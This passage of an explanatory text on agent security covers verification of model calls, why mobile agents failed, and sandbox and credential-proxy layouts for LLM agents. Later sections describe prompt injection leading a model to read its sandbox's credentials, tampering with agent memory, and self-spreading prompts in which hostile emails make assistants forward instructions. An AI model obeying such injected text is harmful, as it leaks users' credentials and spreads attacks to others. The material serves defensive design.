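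The verifier checks the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit the rules in the identity document, and looks for the claimed output in the reply. Providers don't have to change anything, but the verifier must trust that the notary is not helping the operator cheat.

Grigor and colleagues timed short messages to five models. The TEE column shows an alternative that sends the messages through a trusted execution environment, which can read them. The figures in brackets compare notarized calls with direct ones.

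| Model | Direct call (s) | Through a TEE (s) | Notarized, first message (s) | Notarized, 32nd message (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 (1.5×) | 7.30 (3.3×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 (1.4×) | 6.61 (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 (1.2×) | 8.86 (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 (1.8×) | 5.94 (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 (1.8×) | 6.03 (6.7×) |

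They describe the cost as typically less than three times that of a direct call. This is true of every first message, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below three times. The cost rises because each request includes the whole conversation so far. Summarizing older messages would slow the increase. The researchers' notaries allowed only 64 KB in each direction per session, which is too little for a coding agent that sends hundreds of kilobytes of source code.

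### The trading agent

Grigor and colleagues used VET to build VeriTrade, an agent that trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. It collects prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to trade. The market data is public, so VeriTrade fetches it through a TEE. It uses a notary for requests to the model because they contain an access key and may contain confidential prompts. A notarized decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's messages also went through a TEE. The delay matters little to an agent that trades only occasionally.

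VeriTrade submits its evidence with each decision, so anyone can check that the decision came from the declared agent and that the operator did not alter it. This addresses the cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents.

The operator can still withhold or delay a decision, or run the agent repeatedly and publish only the result it likes best. If VeriTrade promised a decision every hour, investors would notice a missing one, but not the extra runs. The operator could also present an old decision as new, though trusted timestamps would make this harder.

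### Checking the model's own work

A notarized transcript shows which server replied, but not which model produced the reply. In the GPT-4o test, the server belonged to a company called RedPill, so a verifier would have to trust RedPill to supply GPT-4o. Some resellers appear to have substituted other models. Grigor and colleagues compare several ways of checking a computation or its source:

| Method | What the verifier trusts | Approximate cost compared with no verification |
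|---|---|---|
| Run the model in a TEE | The TEE and its manufacturer | 1–1.3 times |
| Send messages through a TEE | The TEE, its manufacturer and the service | About the same |
| Notarize the messages | The notary and the service | 2–5 times |
| Have several parties repeat the work | That most of them are honest | One full run per party |
| Repeat the work only if someone objects | That most are honest and somebody checks | About the same if nobody objects |
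| Attach a cryptographic proof | The cryptography | 100–10,000 times |

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. In the 1990s, Yee suggested a similar proof for mobile agents, which would let an owner check that an agent had run correctly by reading only a few bits. Hohl dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew an efficient way to construct the proofs. Researchers have since found much better methods, but these are still too slow for large models. According to Grigor and colleagues, one system takes about 15 seconds to prove a single output of LeNet-5, a network with 61,000 parameters. A notarized call to Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model took about 3 seconds but proved only where the answer came from.

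Checking a fingerprint of the model's computation takes less computation. In January 2025, the AI company Prime Intellect published TOPLOC, which records some of the largest internal values a model produces while generating text. A verifier runs the finished text through the same model and checks that the values match, apart from small rounding differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the company's tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The verifier needs a copy of the model, so an outside customer cannot use the method on a model whose weights are secret.

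### When detection deters

A dishonest host will still cheat if it expects to gain more than it loses. If cheating earns g, the owner detects and proves it with probability p, and the penalty is L, then cheating loses money on average only when pL > g. If stealing a sale earns Delta $30 and owners check one trip in 100, the penalty must exceed $3,000. Checking only on suspicion makes p especially low for attacks that look normal, such as undercutting a competitor by one dollar.

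The penalty can also be imposed only if the offender can be identified. If an anonymous reseller of model access signed a trace, the signature would prove which key was used, but Chris still wouldn't know whom to sue.

Even if a known company did the tampering, Chris has to detect it in time for a remedy. He can ask for a refund if he discovers next week that he paid $15 too much, but no refund will recover a stolen passport scan. Jansen and Karygiannis suggested dividing the work between two agents. A "window shopping" agent could visit sellers without any authority to pay, while a second stayed on a trusted machine to complete the purchase and sign the receipt. If a host corrupted the first agent, Chris might get a poor recommendation, but he could still check the fare before paying.

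## Why mobile agents were abandoned and what replaced them

In 2000, a public list kept by Fritz Hohl contained 72 mobile-agent systems. Developers had released about one a month since Telescript, but the field's main conference met for the last time in 2002. In 2007, Carzaniga and colleagues could find no widespread application of mobile agents.

Besides being vulnerable to malicious hosts, mobile agents were hard to manage and often slow. Most of their proposed uses had simpler solutions, and the first commercial network for them closed after two years with few customers.

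### Vigna's ten reasons

In 2004, Vigna listed ten reasons why mobile agents failed. Four concern security: a host cannot easily establish whose agent has arrived, a malicious host can alter an agent, an agent cannot keep secrets from its host, and mobile agents resemble worms. The other six would apply even if every host were honest. Mobile agents perform badly and are hard to design, develop and test. They also need special software on every host they might visit, and they have no common language for dealing with the services on those hosts.

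Poor performance was a serious problem for a technology whose supporters had promised to reduce network traffic. An agent that collects information grows at every stop. Suppose its code takes up c kilobytes and it collects r kilobytes at each of n sites. It makes n + 1 journeys, including the one home, and carries everything it has collected so far. The total traffic is:

(n + 1)c + r(1 + 2 + … + n) = (n + 1)c + rn(n + 1)/2

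If the owner instead sends the code to each of n sites separately and each site returns its results directly, the total data transferred is n(c + r), where c is the size of the code and r is the size of the results from each site. With 6 KB of code and 20 KB of results from each of ten sites, the mobile agent transfers 1,166 KB and the separate requests transfer 260 KB.

An agent that can condense its findings avoids this growth. Carzaniga and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for the busiest connection in a network and needs to store only one figure. Network management was one of the few areas where they found large savings. Agents also reduced the load on the central management station, which could otherwise become congested during a fault.

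Agents were also difficult to manage. An agent might visit hosts in an unplanned order and encounter programs its author had never seen, so it was hard to test thoroughly. Carzaniga and colleagues also ask how an owner could update an obsolete agent that is running at an unknown location.

### Uses that had other solutions

In 1995, Harrison, Chess and Kershenbaum of IBM argued that other techniques could do essentially everything mobile agents could. In White's example of deleting files on a server, for instance, the user can send the server a short script that deletes the files, which saves as many messages as sending an agent.

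In 1999, Milojicic interviewed several leading researchers for *Mobile agent applications*, and even supporters of mobile agents largely agreed. Danny Lange, who had led the Aglets project, said that client-server designs could do almost everything agents did, though less flexibly. Dag Johansen's group in Norway had started with agents that visited several hosts, but found that most of its real applications needed only one hop. In one application, a 5 or 6 KB agent filtered satellite images where they were stored, which saved much traffic because the store held terabytes.

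David Kotz of Dartmouth College pointed out that hosts had little reason to run other people's agents. The owner of a web server wants people to see its content, but gains nothing from letting a stranger's agent use the machine to compute digits of pi. His group had invited organizations around the world to run each other's agents, and only five people had joined.

In *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*, Kotz and Gray (1999) predicted that nearly all major websites would accept some form of mobile code or mobile agents within a few years. They thought the case for agents rested on using one framework for many tasks, since each task alone usually had an equally good solution without agents. They also foresaw that websites funded by advertising might refuse agents, because agents don't look at ads.

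### Telescript's commercial failure

General Magic's customers needed a handheld device and a network that accepted agents. Motorola's Envoy cost $1,500 at launch, and data charges could exceed $400 a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. The Envoy's wireless network was slow and had patchy coverage. Sony's competing device didn't sell well either.

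AT&T opened PersonaLink, its Telescript network, in September 1994. *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported that by April 1996 it was still the only commercial online service using Telescript and had attracted little business. In July, AT&T (1996) announced that it would close the network on 30 August. It described the closure as part of a move from proprietary networks to the Internet and did not mention security.

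General Magic's main argument for agents was that connections were expensive, but that expense also made its devices too costly for most people. As connections became cheaper, the advantage of sending an agent shrank. Charles Petrie of Stanford University said in his interview with Milojicic that General Magic had assumed bandwidth would stay scarce, and had never shown that sending agents used less of it than exchanging messages.

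### How much security explains

Carzaniga and colleagues say security was arguably the primary reason mobile agents failed, but they also blame complexity. They warn that their paper is partly personal opinion, and that it is hard to tell whether the lack of a reliable, secure system caused the lack of applications or resulted from it.

Closed networks offer a partial test of whether security was the only obstacle to mobile agents. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) summarizes a discussion in which researchers noted that a university or telephone company could run agents entirely on its own machines. Malicious hosts are a much smaller problem there, so if security had been the only obstacle, agents should have become common inside such organizations. They did not, even in network management, and Carzaniga and colleagues attribute their failure in that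 field partly to competition from established products.

The history of web scripts also suggests that demand mattered. Scripts had serious security problems, but browser makers spent years containing them because people wanted what scripts made possible. Mobile agents have not returned, even though processors that can partly hide a program from the machine's owner have been available since 2015.

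Mobile agents were probably abandoned because they were unsafe where they offered the most. In an open market, an agent that could travel among competing sellers promised something new, but those sellers had reasons to cheat it. Agents were safe inside one organization, but older methods were good enough there. This explanation is a judgment, because nobody offered the public a secure, inexpensive mobile-agent system and measured how many people used it. Telescript's closure doesn't show whether its protections would have withstood attack.

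### The program that stays at home

The designs that succeeded move less between hosts than mobile agents did. Client-server programs send only requests. Web pages and database queries send code, but it runs on one host and does not carry a running program's state to another.

Researchers working on "active networks" made the same change on a smaller scale. They first designed packets that carried their own routing code, making each packet a small mobile agent. This was too inefficient, so later packets carried only a label identifying the code that each router should download and keep for related packets.

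Keeping the program on its home machine removes much of the malicious-host problem. If Chris's program requests fares from United and American separately, American sees only a route and a date, so it quotes $285 instead of undercutting United by a dollar. If American delays its answer, the program can book with United before United's offer expires.

American Airlines can lie about its baggage fees whether or not Chris sends it code to run. If he does, the airline can also read the code and falsify the result, so he should leave his $400 limit out of the code and apply it on his own computer.

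Several of Vigna's other objections also no longer apply. The server has to identify only the customer making the request, private keys stay on the customer's machine, and the owner can update a single copy of the program.

### Three layouts for an LLM agent

With an LLM agent, the designer has to make this choice separately for the harness, the generated code and the credentials. The model often runs on its provider's servers in any case. Suppose Chris rents a sandbox from a hosting company, and a malicious software package gives an attacker control of everything inside it:

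| Layout | What the sandbox contains | What the attacker gains | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the sandbox | The harness, its log, the generated code, Chris's card number, and his airline and model-provider keys | All of these, including the power to book flights and to use the keys elsewhere later | Very little |
| Harness at home | The generated code and the fares it compares | The fares, and the chance to return a false ranking or hostile text | The card, the keys, the log and the $400 limit |
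| Harness at home, with a credential proxy | The generated code, the fares and a connection to the proxy | The same, plus any request the proxy permits while the connection works | The keys themselves, and any action the proxy refuses |

The first layout is closest to a 1990s mobile agent. Anthropic originally built its Managed Agents service this way, with the harness, the log and the generated code in one container. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection only had to get the model to read the credentials in its own environment. An attacker with those credentials could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

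*The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) adds that an attacker can more easily copy an agent's code and prompts when the agent runs inside the sandbox. It also quotes the developer Nuno Campos, who notes that no part of an agent set up this way can have more privileges than the shell that runs generated code. Any program the model writes can therefore pay for Chris's flight if the harness can.

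This layout has practical advantages. It resembles an agent running on a developer's laptop, and the harness can work directly with the files. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the layout convenient for prototypes but recommends keeping sensitive control work outside the sandbox.

In the second layout, the harness uses the sandbox as a tool, sending it a program and getting back text. Chase points out that a task with many small steps can be slower this way, because every call crosses the network. But when Anthropic moved its harness out of the container, the median time to a session's first output fell by about 60%, because the service no longer had to start a container for a session that might not need one.

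An attacker who takes over the sandbox doesn't gain control of Chris's harness, but the text the sandbox returns can still influence the model. The harness should therefore treat a ranking from the sandbox as untrusted data, as it would a fare page.

### What a credential proxy protects

The second layout is not enough if the generated program has to log in to American's fare service, because putting the password in the sandbox would expose it again. The third layout sends the program's requests through a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the password to approved requests, as OpenShell's supervisor does. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* explains that an agent usually needs the effect of a credential but does not need to hold it.

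Anthropic's proxy for tool servers works similarly. It receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential, so an attacker who takes over the harness cannot copy it either.

An attacker in the sandbox can still ask the proxy to act, which makes the proxy a possible confused deputy. If it approves every request to American, the attacker can book flights on Chris's account without knowing his password. A safer proxy would let the sandbox look up fares but not make bookings. The harness could then make the booking through a separate tool with a $400 limit.

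Anthropic considered giving sandboxes credentials with narrow permissions, but objected that this assumes limits on what a model can do with a restricted token, and that models keep getting more capable. A proxy that allows too much has the same weakness, although its owner can cut off access without replacing the credential. A flaw in the proxy could also expose the credentials of every agent that uses it.

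A sandbox usually has to hold some secret to identify itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that generated code can read the key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits the damage by making this key work only for connecting sandboxes. Anthropic uses a comparable key for sandboxes that customers run themselves, and says it can detect unusual use but cannot know that a key has leaked. The customer has to revoke a leaked key.

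These designs are recent, and many agents may not use them. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* states that agents in most production deployments still carry their authentication tokens.

### Pressure to send agents out again

Language models have revived an old argument for moving code to data. Providers charge by the token, and everything the model reads takes time to process. If an airline returns 5,000 fares of 100 tokens each, reading them all takes 500,000 tokens. A program that returns only the ten cheapest reduces this to 1,000. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes this technique, in which the agent's code filters and combines tool results before they reach the model.

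Chris's harness can save those tokens by downloading the fares to his own sandbox and filtering them there instead of on the airline's computer, so American cannot see his preferences. Network traffic is now usually cheap enough for this. Sending code to the data's owner still makes sense when the data is too large to move, as with Johansen's satellite images, or when the owner won't release it.

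Hosting is a stronger pressure to move the program off the user's computer. OpenAI's service runs the harness on its own computers and can keep an agent working for days, so Chris can switch off his laptop, much as White's users could disconnect their handheld devices. But Chris has to trust only one host, which he chose and which isn't selling him the ticket, whereas a mobile agent's user had to trust every airline the agent visited.

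Companies with private data can instead run an agent's tools on their own machines while Anthropic runs the harness, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes. The files stay with the customer, but anything a tool returns to the model leaves those machines. The customer also has to restrict the sandbox's network access, according to Anthropic's *Security model*.

Agents have also started to carry state between machines again. OpenAI's software can save the harness's position in a task, including the user's approvals, and resume from it later. It can also copy a sandbox's files into a new sandbox. Mobile agents did something similar when they packed up their data and continued elsewhere, and the risk is similar too. If an attacker plants a file in the first sandbox, the new one may start with the same file.

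OpenAI advises developers not to save secrets or local tokens with the other files. Memory also needs protection from changes. Anthropic warns that commands in a customer's sandbox can alter the local copy of an agent's memory, and that later tool calls in the session may read the altered version. Keeping the original outside the sandbox lets the next session start from an unaltered copy but does not undo decisions the agent has already made.

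### Worms and self-spreading prompts

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Vigna noted that a mobile agent also sends itself to a remote computer and starts running there, so a network built to accept agents would help worms spread. Kotz told Milojicic in 1999 that many people saw mobile agents as just another kind of virus.

Something similar can happen with LLM agents even if they don't accept running programs. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that spread between AI assistants in test systems. A hostile email tells an assistant to include the same instructions in the messages it sends, and the recipients' assistants do the same. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how far it would spread among real users, whose agents have different models, tools and permissions.

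Such a prompt keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. If each agent sends 20 messages and 3% succeed, it infects 0.6 agents on average, and the outbreak dies out. If 10% succeed, it infects two, and the outbreak grows. A harness that lets an agent write to only five new recipients a day without approval would slow the spread even if the model obeyed every hostile instruction.
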